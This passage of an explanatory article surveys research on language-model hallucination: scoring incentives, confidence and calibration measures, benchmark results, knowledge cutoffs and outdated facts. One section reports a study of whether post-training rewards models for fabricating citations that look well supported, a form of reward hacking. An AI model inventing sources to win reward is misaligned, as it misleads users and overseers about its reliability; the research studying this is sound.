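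Unlike the next-token loss, these rewards depend on whether the model's answer matches an answer key or a document. The key can contain mistakes or go out of date, so training can still reward wrong answers.

### Is scoring the reason the problem persists?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive argument on the grounds that a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. But "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and the experiments by Wei and colleagues show that rewards can make it much more or less likely. The objection is stronger against the idea that rewards alone are enough, because a model also needs some internal signal of which answers are likely to be wrong to abstain on the right questions.

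*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations. One is a proof that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. The other is that post-training can reward models for agreeing with the people who rate them. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. OpenAI's claim is compatible with the proof if the proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a failure, including abstention, which is much less harmful than a hallucination.

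Naboulsi (2026) tested the incentive account on invented references in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* The study used 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. Some had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and the rest were about things that didn't exist, so any citation would be fabricated. Across twelve versions of open models, the fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after.

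Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three base models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. A scoring model given only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

These results are what we would expect if training rewarded answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. A model trained to follow instructions might also invent citations simply because the user asked for some. The measured fabrication rates may be somewhat too high, because the AI judge that checked references on the web sometimes failed to find real works. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that settling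 the question would require changing the reward during training.

Scoring is probably one important cause. Rewarding accuracy can clearly make models abstain less, and most benchmarks create the same incentive. But developers don't have to train on leaderboard scores, and three of the *Nature* paper's four authors have worked for OpenAI, which chooses its own rewards. The heavy losses under stated penalties also suggest that a better scoring rule would not be enough while models misjudge how likely they are to be right.

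### Four ways to measure confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. This works well for base models on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. It works less well for longer answers because the token probabilities are multiplied. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of only 0.35, even if the model gives the fact itself a high probability. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also describes how answers with the same meaning, such as "It opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931", divide the probability between them.

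Post-training often makes a model's token probabilities an even less reliable measure of whether its answer is right. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared up to 20 open models on scientific and mathematical questions, using 685,000 responses. Many post-trained models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one answer letter whether or not it was right. Among models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's gpt-oss did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mostly avoided it. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain the variation, but they had no access to the details.

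**Stated confidence.** A user can also ask the model how sure it is. Müller and colleagues found that most post-trained models kept giving the same few high numbers, which were unrelated to whether their answers were right.

Newer commercial models vary much more. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation, some asked for a specific word in a well-known book, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

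Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than honest random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, did worst, at 0.367.

More capable models can still be badly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question answering by AI agents and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Its confidence was almost the same whether the evidence was easy to find or buried. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident otherwise.

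The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be much larger on harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, or about 54 conjectures, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). This shows how poor a model's self-assessment can be, but not how often it gets facts wrong, because predicting whether one can find a proof is different from judging whether one remembers a fact.

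A model chooses its tokens partly at random, so asking it the same question ten times can produce different answers. The share of samples that agree on the most common answer is one measure of the model's confidence. The safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment used this method with only two samples.

**Semantic entropy.** This measure also takes account of how the remaining answers are spread. A second model groups the samples by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If $P_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$, the entropy is

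$$H = -\sum_k P_k \log P_k$$

The table shows some possible results for the invented Arden Bridge, assuming that it really opened in 1931.

| Ten sampled answers | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 every time | 100% | 0 |
| Six 1931, three 1934, one 1929 | 60% | 0.90 |
| Ten different years | 10% | 2.30 |
| 1934 every time | 100% | 0 |

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that when a base model answers briefly, the share of its samples that agree on an answer closely matches the probability that the answer is correct.

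Their explanation resembles the argument for a small $\delta$. If answers with 70% agreement were right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by making them a little less likely. To do so, it must be able to predict which answer it will give before it starts. That is difficult when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, and calibration did break down when models reasoned step by step. It also broke down after post-training with reinforcement learning.

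Müller and colleagues, however, tested post-trained models that reasoned at length and found that agreement was the only one of their four sequence-level measures that worked well. The tasks may explain some of the conflict. Their models judged each multiple-choice option separately as right or wrong, while Nakkiran and colleagues let models produce their own answers. Müller and colleagues' main comparison also measured how closely accuracy rose with confidence, so a model that was always 15 points too confident could still score very well. Agreement therefore seems to be a good way to rank a post-trained model's answers, but it is less clear that 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being right.

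The last row of the table shows a failure that more sampling can't fix, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error. In a pilot test with Llama 3 8B, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of hallucinations were identical across ten samples. It proposes training models to vary their answers more when uncertain. Outdated facts are especially likely to go undetected, because a model may well repeat the old answer in every sample.

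### How often leading models guess now

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, November 2025) tests both what models know and whether they abstain when unsure. It has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects including law, health and software. The models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with partly correct answers and abstentions counting as zero.

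At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a program would get by abstaining on every question. They were Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8), GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{abstained}}$$

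OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a hallucination rate of about 86%, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*. That is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly. It answered 57% of all questions correctly and gave wrong answers to about 37% (86% of the remaining 43%). Subtracting 37 from 57 gives its net score of 20. The calculation is approximate because the accuracy and net score come from a higher reasoning setting than the hallucination rate.

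| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original | 46% | 20% | 36% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Original | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

Several entries are calculated from the published figures, including all the percentages of wrong answers and Fable 5.2's hallucination rate. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.7 but scored lower because it guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

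As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67. That isn't directly comparable with the leading score of 4.8 a year earlier, because the company has since removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new set, so comparing the two scores probably understates the progress. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions, but models score almost the same on those as on the private ones, which suggests that developers haven't just trained on the answers.

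Versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates among leading models, about 4%. Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91% on the original questions, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. A low rate isn't impressive by itself, because a model can achieve one by abstaining whenever it would otherwise be wrong or by hardly answering at all. In June 2026 the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that Artificial Analysis also tested. Gemini 4 Carbon does more than abstain, since it had the best net score of any model when it came out in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

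Which model is more reliable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Fable 5.2 gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong, while a model with a hallucination rate of 4% gets fewer than four wrong, however many it answers correctly. If the penalty were 9 instead of 1, the same answers would give Fable 5.2 a score of −29, lower than the zero it would get for answering nothing. A model with a 4% rate would stay above zero if it answered at least 27% of the questions correctly. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

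The fall in guessing is also what Kalai and colleagues would predict from their incentive argument. Artificial Analysis counts AA-Omniscience towards its main ranking of models, so developers now lose points for errors on a leaderboard that people watch. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's higher ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. However, Google may have reduced guessing for other reasons, such as customer complaints.

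These scores mostly concern settled facts. When the test began, fewer than 2% of its questions had answers that first became available in 2025, so a model could do very well without detecting that something it learned had since changed.

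## What is a knowledge cutoff, and does a model know what year it is?

A knowledge cutoff is the date when a model's training text ends, as stated by its developer. Some developers publish a single date, but Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two for each Claude model: a training data cutoff, when the text ends, and a reliable knowledge cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The table also draws on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google's *Gemini models*.

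| Model | Single stated date | Reliable knowledge | End of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2025 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | June 2026 | June 2026 |

Anthropic lists June 2026 for all its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

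Models are already out of date when they are released. Google last updated Gemini 3 Pro Preview in November 2025, ten months after its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, the day John Ternus took over at Apple. The model's weights could reflect the April announcement that he would take over, but not the handover itself.

A single cutoff date can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives one date per model, but the date for Sonnet 4.6, August 2025, is the end of its reliable knowledge, while the date for Haiku 4.5, July 2025, is the end of its training data.

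### Why a cutoff isn't a sharp edge

People keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before any cutoff are thinly covered. GPT-6 Astra's training text stops at the end of April 2026, so it can contain only the first few weeks of articles about Apple's choice of Ternus, and not the later interviews, profiles and updated reference pages. By comparison, almost 15 years of text names Tim Cook as chief executive. This thin coverage is probably one reason why Anthropic's two dates are often several months apart. The dates coincide for Fable 5.1, but "most extensive and reliable" sets no threshold, so the model could still know much less about June 2026 than about June 2024.

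Much of a model's training text comes from web crawls, which download pages as they stand on a given day. Many of those pages are years out of date, so a developer who adds a crawl from 2023 may mostly be adding text from before 2023.

### Dating a model by the text it predicts best

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured this for Wikipedia. They defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model matches most closely, and they measured the match with perplexity, which comes directly from the next-token loss $L$:

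$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

The sentence "Tim Cook runs Apple." had a loss of about 1.55 in the earlier example, which gives a perplexity of about 4.7. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.7 equally likely tokens. Text that a model saw often in training tends to have low perplexity. The method has four steps:

1. Take about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and collect a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
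2. Calculate the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

Pythia and two other open models trained on The Pile had a clear dip at March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that The Pile's creators deliberately included three times. RedPajama's training text contained a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model predicted versions from mid-2019 best.

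Because RedPajama's training text is public, Cheng and colleagues could search it for the cause. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it predated 2023, and most of these came from web crawls. The filters meant to remove duplicates had missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained Wikipedia pages that other sites had copied.

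Removing duplicates from the training data can make a model's knowledge more outdated. A version of Pythia trained without the extra copies of 2020 Wikipedia had an earlier effective cutoff than the original.

The method requires access to a model's token probabilities, and confirming the result requires the training text. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marc Marone, one of the researchers, says they also analysed some closed models but couldn't verify the findings. Perplexity is also only indirect evidence of how a model will answer. It depends on every word of a page, and most of those words have nothing to do with who currently holds an office, so a model could predict the 2019 version best and still give some answers from 2022.

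### Dating a model with questions about the news

Testing a model with questions about dated events requires only its answers, so the method also works on closed models. For Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, the difficulty was finding questions that a model trained before the event couldn't answer. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news stories published between 2021 and 2025, then kept 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict. They kept "On what date did Adan Canto pass away?" but not a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They told each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate, and a second model scored the answers from 0 to 2.

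An algorithm then looked for dates at which the average score changed abruptly. Suppose eight answers, ordered by the dates of the events, score 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Their average is 1, and the squared differences from it add up to 6. If the first four answers and the last four each get their own average, the total falls to 1.5. An algorithm of this kind splits the series there if the reduction of 4.5 is larger than a fixed penalty. The penalty prevents splits at every small fluctuation.

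The table shows six models from 2025. The third column gives the cutoff that the model itself stated when asked.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Detected drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
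| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff is a poor way to find it. All six models gave an earlier date than their developers did, and gpt-oss-120b's was nearly three years earlier.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model whose score drops twice may have gone through two stages of training that ended at different times. In Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. But 12 of the models they tested, from nine developers, had their first drop in February 2023. A shared source of web text, or a change in the difficulty of the questions, seems more likely than nine developers all ending a training stage in the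 same month.

### Refusing after the cutoff

Refusal rates after the last detected drop ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models had the same instructions and none had much information about these events, so the differences mainly reflect how post-training taught them to respond when they lacked an answer. Gemma 3 4B answered most of the questions and averaged 0.14 out of 2, so most of its answers were wrong. Size may also matter, since the larger Gemma 3 model refused far more often.

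A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model can recognise what it is missing. Many of the questions included a date, such as "early on December 4, 2024", and a model could learn to refuse whenever the date was later than its cutoff. Such refusals could also hide things the model had learned and make the detected cutoff too early.

Ordinary questions often don't include a date that would make a model refuse to answer. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers required action. Its answer relied on outdated American standards and included neither the EU limit, which was set at this level in February 2024, nor a warning that the information might be old.

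### The year implied by verb tense

A model could handle such questions better if it had a usable estimate of the current date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found two such estimates, which come from different stages of training and can differ.

The first is implicit in grammar. After "In 1960 there", a model gives a high probability to "was" or "were", and after "In 2045 there" it favours "is", "are" or "will". The implied year is the first one for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms:

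$$p(\text{was}) + p(\text{were}) < p(\text{is}) + p(\text{are}) + p(\text{will})$$

Suppose the past forms had a total probability of 0.52 and the other forms 0.40 after "In 2022 there", and the past forms had 0.38 and the other forms 0.54 after "In 2023 there". The implied year would then be 2023.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested 13 base models. The implied year matched the year the training data ended for four of them. It was off by one year for seven and by two years for the other two, an average error of 0.85 years. The table compares the results for five of the models with those from the perplexity method.

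| Model | End of training data | Wikipedia version predicted best | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | Early 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

Perplexity was off by 2.71 years on average, so verb tense is much better for estimating when a model's training data ended. But Cheng and colleagues designed their method to find which version of a source dominates the training text, so its estimate may be correct even if it differs from the end of the training data by several years. For example, RedPajama's training data ended in 2023, but most of its Wikipedia text was older.

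Adding a month to the prompt, as in "In 2023 May there", reduced the average error slightly, to nine months. More than half of the total error came from OLMo2-7B, for which this version gave January 2029. Without that model, the average would have been under five months.

The implied year comes from pretraining. OLMo2 is pretrained first on general web text and then on a smaller, curated collection. The implied year of OLMo2-1B was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second, and it changed little in post-training. The researchers also counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training text. Those counts alone implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second, so the model seems to have learned the pattern from how people write about past and future years.

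### The year a model states

The second estimate comes from asking the model directly, with questions such as "As of today, what is the year?" Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the answers to ten such prompts. Before post-training, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first stage of post-training, which trains the model on example conversations, it always answered 2023.

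To find out why, they repeated this stage with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021, so learning to follow instructions was enough to make its answers agree. When they instead moved all the years in the examples forward by 200, the model answered 2223, so the years in the examples determine the answer even if they are absurd.

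The two estimates also seem to depend on different computations. In OLMo2-7B, a single direction in the activations for the year token largely controlled the tense. Copying the value along this direction from a prompt with a future year into one with a past year usually made the model switch tense. The researchers found no comparable mechanism for the stated year, because the parts of the network that mattered most changed with the wording of the question.

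### Putting today's date in the prompt

Developers often add the current date to the system prompt, as Meta does with Llama 3. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with the prompt "The current year is [target year]", using every year from 1900 to 2250. Their main model was a version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained with a year in its system prompt. It stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, but its implied year matched the target in only 1.7%. The table shows how often the stated and implied years matched the target in some other models.

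| Model | Stated year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The date can evidently affect which verb tense some models use, but no model came close to matching the tense to the date every time, and larger models didn't consistently do better.

The 1.7% also understates how well the method would work in practice, because hardly anyone needs to tell a model that it is 1900 or 2250. The implied year matched the target for six of the 351 target years. It always fell between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must be among those 12 years. The prompt therefore worked for about half of the years near the model's cutoff, although some of the matches could be coincidental.

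Changing the weights didn't solve the problem either. Training on examples with shifted years always moved the stated year to within a year of the target, but the implied year matched in only one of eight models. The editing method ROME changed the stated year but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. Another editing method, MEMIT, brought the implied year to within six years of each of the eight targets, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

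Putting the current date in the prompt is still sensible, because a model can use it to calculate someone's age or work out that a planned event should have happened by now. To judge how old its knowledge is, a model also needs its cutoff date, which models often get wrong, so it helps to supply both. A model may still reject the current date, as Gemini 3 did in a widely shared exchange in November 2025.

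A model given the date may still answer ordinary questions correctly despite the mismatch between the two years. For example, it could favour the wrong tense after "In 2025 there" and still use the date correctly when asked how long ago something happened. A correct implied year also doesn't mean that a model will give current facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two OLMo2 models for the latest holders of 18 titles and offices, and the latest hosts of events such as the Olympics, without supplying a date. They counted an answer as current if it was correct when the training data ended in 2023.

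| Response | Base models | After the first stage of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 4% | 25% |
| Real but older | 81% | About 16% |
| Invented | 15% | 5% |
| Refused | 0% | 54% |

Asking the same questions with and without today's date in the prompt would directly test the usual practice. The date could make a model more likely to refuse or to warn that its answer may be old, but it couldn't supply a name that was missing from the training text. But missing text doesn't explain most of these errors. The base models' verb tenses implied that the current year was 2023 or 2024, and their training data ran to the end of 2023, yet four out of five of their answers were older.

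## Why do models repeat facts that are no longer true?

A model can give an outdated name for two reasons. If the change came after its training text ended, the weights contain nothing about the successor, and rewording the question can produce the right name only by luck. Or the training text may have named both people, and the model gives more probability to the one who has left. That could explain many of the OLMo2 answers, which were out of date even compared with the models' own training text.

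Suppose 900 training documents name a company's old chief executive and 100 name the new one. A model that matches these frequencies would answer an undated question with the old name 90% of the time, and if it always output its most likely answer, it would never give the new one. Suppose also that 85 of the documents carry a date after the handover, and 80 of those give the new name. If the model had learned to use the dates, starting the question with such a date would raise the probability of the new name to 94% without any change to the model's weights. Removing falsehoods from the training text wouldn't help much, because most of the 900 documents were true when people wrote them.

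Early benchmarks of changing facts did little to show whether a model that gives an outdated answer has also learned the new one. TempLAMA (2022) consists entirely of facts that can change, according to *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024). FreshQA has a fixed set of questions whose answers annotators recheck every week, according to *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026). *Carpe Diem* (2023) stored both an outdated and an updated answer for each revised Wikipedia fact, which lets researchers tell outdated answers from other errors. *EvoWiki* (2024) sorted facts into those that had stayed the same, those that had changed, and those that first appeared after a model's cutoff.

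### When the weights hold both names

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for cases where a model had learned both. They collected 8,746 changes of office between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The posts were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. They tested four base models by comparing the probabilities of the old and new names, averaged per token so that long names weren't at a disadvantage. A change counted as a conflict if it met three conditions:

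1. After an undated question ("Who is the CEO of...?"), the old name is more probable.
2. After a dated one ("As of 2024, who was the CEO of...?"), the new name is more probable.
3. With the date, the tokens of the new name have an average log-probability of at least −3, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token.

The last condition excludes names that the model barely associates with the post. The conflict rates below exclude changes that failed this condition.

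| Base model | Conflicts | Conflict rate | New name ahead after adding a short date | New name ahead after copying activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 101 | 4.1% | 61% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 248 | 7.1% | 78% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 481 | 8.5% | 79% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 596 | 10.3% | 81% | 82% |

Placing a short date such as "In 2024:" before the undated question recovered 61% to 81% of the cases. Hossain and colleagues had picked these cases because a dated question favoured the new name, so that question would recover all of them by definition. The short date is a different cue, so its results show that the effect doesn't depend on one particular wording. Telling the model to answer with the most up-to-date fact recovered only 15% to 42%, so a specific date seems to matter more than a request for current information.

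Conflicts were also a minority of the outdated preferences. Every model gave the old name a higher probability for 53% to 54% of all the changes, which is hardly more than we would expect from a model that recognised neither name. In Llama 3.1, only about one in eight of these cases counted as a conflict. In the others, adding a date either left the old name more probable or favoured a new name that the model had barely learned. The benchmark includes many obscure posts, so we can't use these proportions to estimate how often conflicts affect ordinary users, who probably ask more about famous companies and countries.

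Heads of state had the highest conflict rates, from about 7% to 24% depending on the model. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. We would expect this from the invented counts. After an older change, more text has had time to appear with the new name, while after a very recent one, the training data may contain too little of that text for the model to learn the name. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) found a marked drop in accuracy on facts close to the cutoff. Hossain and colleagues didn't count documents, though, so the frequency explanation remains a hypothesis.

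Models can also wrongly favour newer facts. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) found that, in conversations about a past period, the most common error was to switch to the present-day answer. Both this error and repeating outdated facts would make sense if models tended to give whichever answer appeared most often in their training text.

### What copying activations shows

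The last column of the table comes from activation patching. Hossain and colleagues ran a model on the dated question and saved the final token's activations at one layer. They then ran it on the undated question and replaced the final token's activations at the same layer with the saved ones. At the best layer in each model, this put the new name ahead in 72% to 85% of the conflicts. At the early layers they used for comparison, it did so in less than 10%.

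The copied activations were enough to change which name the model preferred, since the weights were unchanged and the second question still had no date. This supports the view that the model had learned both names and that the date affected the choice between them. But part of the result follows from the set-up. A model calculates its next token from the final token's activations in the last layer, and in Llama 3.1 copying worked best at that layer. Copying those activations comes close to copying the dated question's prediction, which the researchers had selected because it favoured the new name. The results from earlier layers are more informative. The effect was already near its peak at layer 22 of 28 in the Qwen models and at layers 18 and 23 of 32 in Mistral and Llama.

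The researchers also averaged the shift that a date causes in the activations and added that average to the activations for undated questions. This put the new name ahead in 29% to 62% of the conflicts, compared with 18% to 31% for a random shift of the same size. The direction of the shift therefore matters, but some of the preferences must have been weak if a random shift could reverse them. On new subjects, adding the shift at an early layer worked at least as well as adding it at the best layer for patching, so the experiment doesn't identify one place where a model stores its preference for the old name.

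In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained small models on biographies of invented people, some of whom were given two conflicting universities or employers. They compared these models with copies that had seen only one version of each biography. Predictions became more certain at the same pace in both until the last few layers, where the models trained on conflicting biographies became less certain. Interventions worked much less well on real subjects. In GPT-2 XL, copying one layer's activations from the conflict-free model changed 21% of the answers about invented people but only 9% of those about real subjects. Hossain and colleagues reported far higher rates, but they had selected cases in which a date was known to change the model's preference.

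### Old provinces in current models

Those experiments used small models. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) found a similar pattern in some leading assistants. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. The researchers gave models old addresses in provinces that had merged into others, and asked which province each place was in. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave the new province at least half the time when the question began "After the 2025 reorganization". Of 67 models, 20 met this threshold, including GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

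When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of these 20 models gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Starting the question with "As of" and a recent month raised that share to 100% for six models, but only to 45% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 20% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The strict scoring makes some models look worse than they were. Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in 2% of its answers but mentioned it in 86%, usually after the old one. The old province is also a defensible answer to a question that names an abolished district. To test this, Phan and Nguyen asked about places by their new names and left out the districts. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85% to 93% of their answers, so their earlier answers probably followed the wording of the question. When the place name had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek still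 gave the old province in 82% of cases and Haiku 5.5 in 49%, and those answers are harder to defend.

The study also tested the usual practice of putting today's date in the system prompt. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. For GPT-6, moving the date into the question as "As of..." cut that rate by 74 percentage points. This may work better because it makes the date part of what the user is asking, rather than only stating what day it is.

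Reasoning helped when the date was in the question: with it, seven of the eight models never gave only the old province. When the date was in the system prompt, however, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) gave only the old province in 70% to 78% of answers even with reasoning. Phan and Nguyen designed these comparisons after seeing their main results and used 80 questions and single runs, so small differences mean little.

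Adding a date to the question can also cause errors. When they were given a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, placed some addresses in a neighbouring province even though the correct province had kept its name. The models' accuracy on such addresses fell by about 20 points.

### Predicting which answers have expired

When a fact changes after a model's training cutoff, the model has no newer answer to recall. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models without search on claims about such changes, and they judged 45.7% to 58.4% of the claims correctly, about the same as chance. At best, a model could signal that its answer might be out of date.

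In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether six assistants have an internal signal that a fact has changed since their training cutoff. The assistants had 2 to 9 billion weights and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. The 3,511 test questions covered 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners. The researchers labelled a fact as changed if the name at the model's cutoff differed from the name in their 2026 copy of Wikidata. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the model's activations at the start of its answer.

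The probe could have guessed the answer from the year in the question, because a question about 2015 rarely concerns a fact that changed after 2022. The main test therefore used only years after the cutoff and facts that were not in the probe's training data. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models. Methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance.

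Those methods fail because a model can give an outdated name with high confidence. On average, 31% of answers that named someone who had left before the cutoff had higher confidence than the median correct answer. Semantic entropy did little better than chance, at 0.54. The probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the directions for correctness and uncertainty, and removing those two directions from the activations hardly affected the probe's performance.

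Elbadry and colleagues then simulated a system that could check 20% of its answers. The table shows what share of the outdated facts it would find with each way of choosing which answers to check.

| Method of choosing | Outdated facts found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Probe for correctness | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the first token | 45% |
| How often the post changed hands before the cutoff | 49% |
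| Probe for changed facts | 63% |

Overall accuracy was 76.5% with the probe and 71.7% with random checking. The simulation replaced every checked answer with the right one, so a real system that had to search the web would probably gain less.

Summed across the six models, the published counts show that about 72% of the wrong answers about changed facts matched nobody in the recorded history of the post, though gaps in the records may account for some of these. Of the answers that did match, more than half named someone who had left before the model's cutoff. For example, Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The right answer was Luis Enrique, whom the club appointed after the cutoff. But Tuchel had left before the cutoff, so the model did not give even the most recent name it could have learned.

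### What could the probe be reading?

A probe can detect that a fact changed after the model's training cutoff. Events after the cutoff cannot affect the weights, so the probe must be using information from the training text to predict which facts were likely to change.

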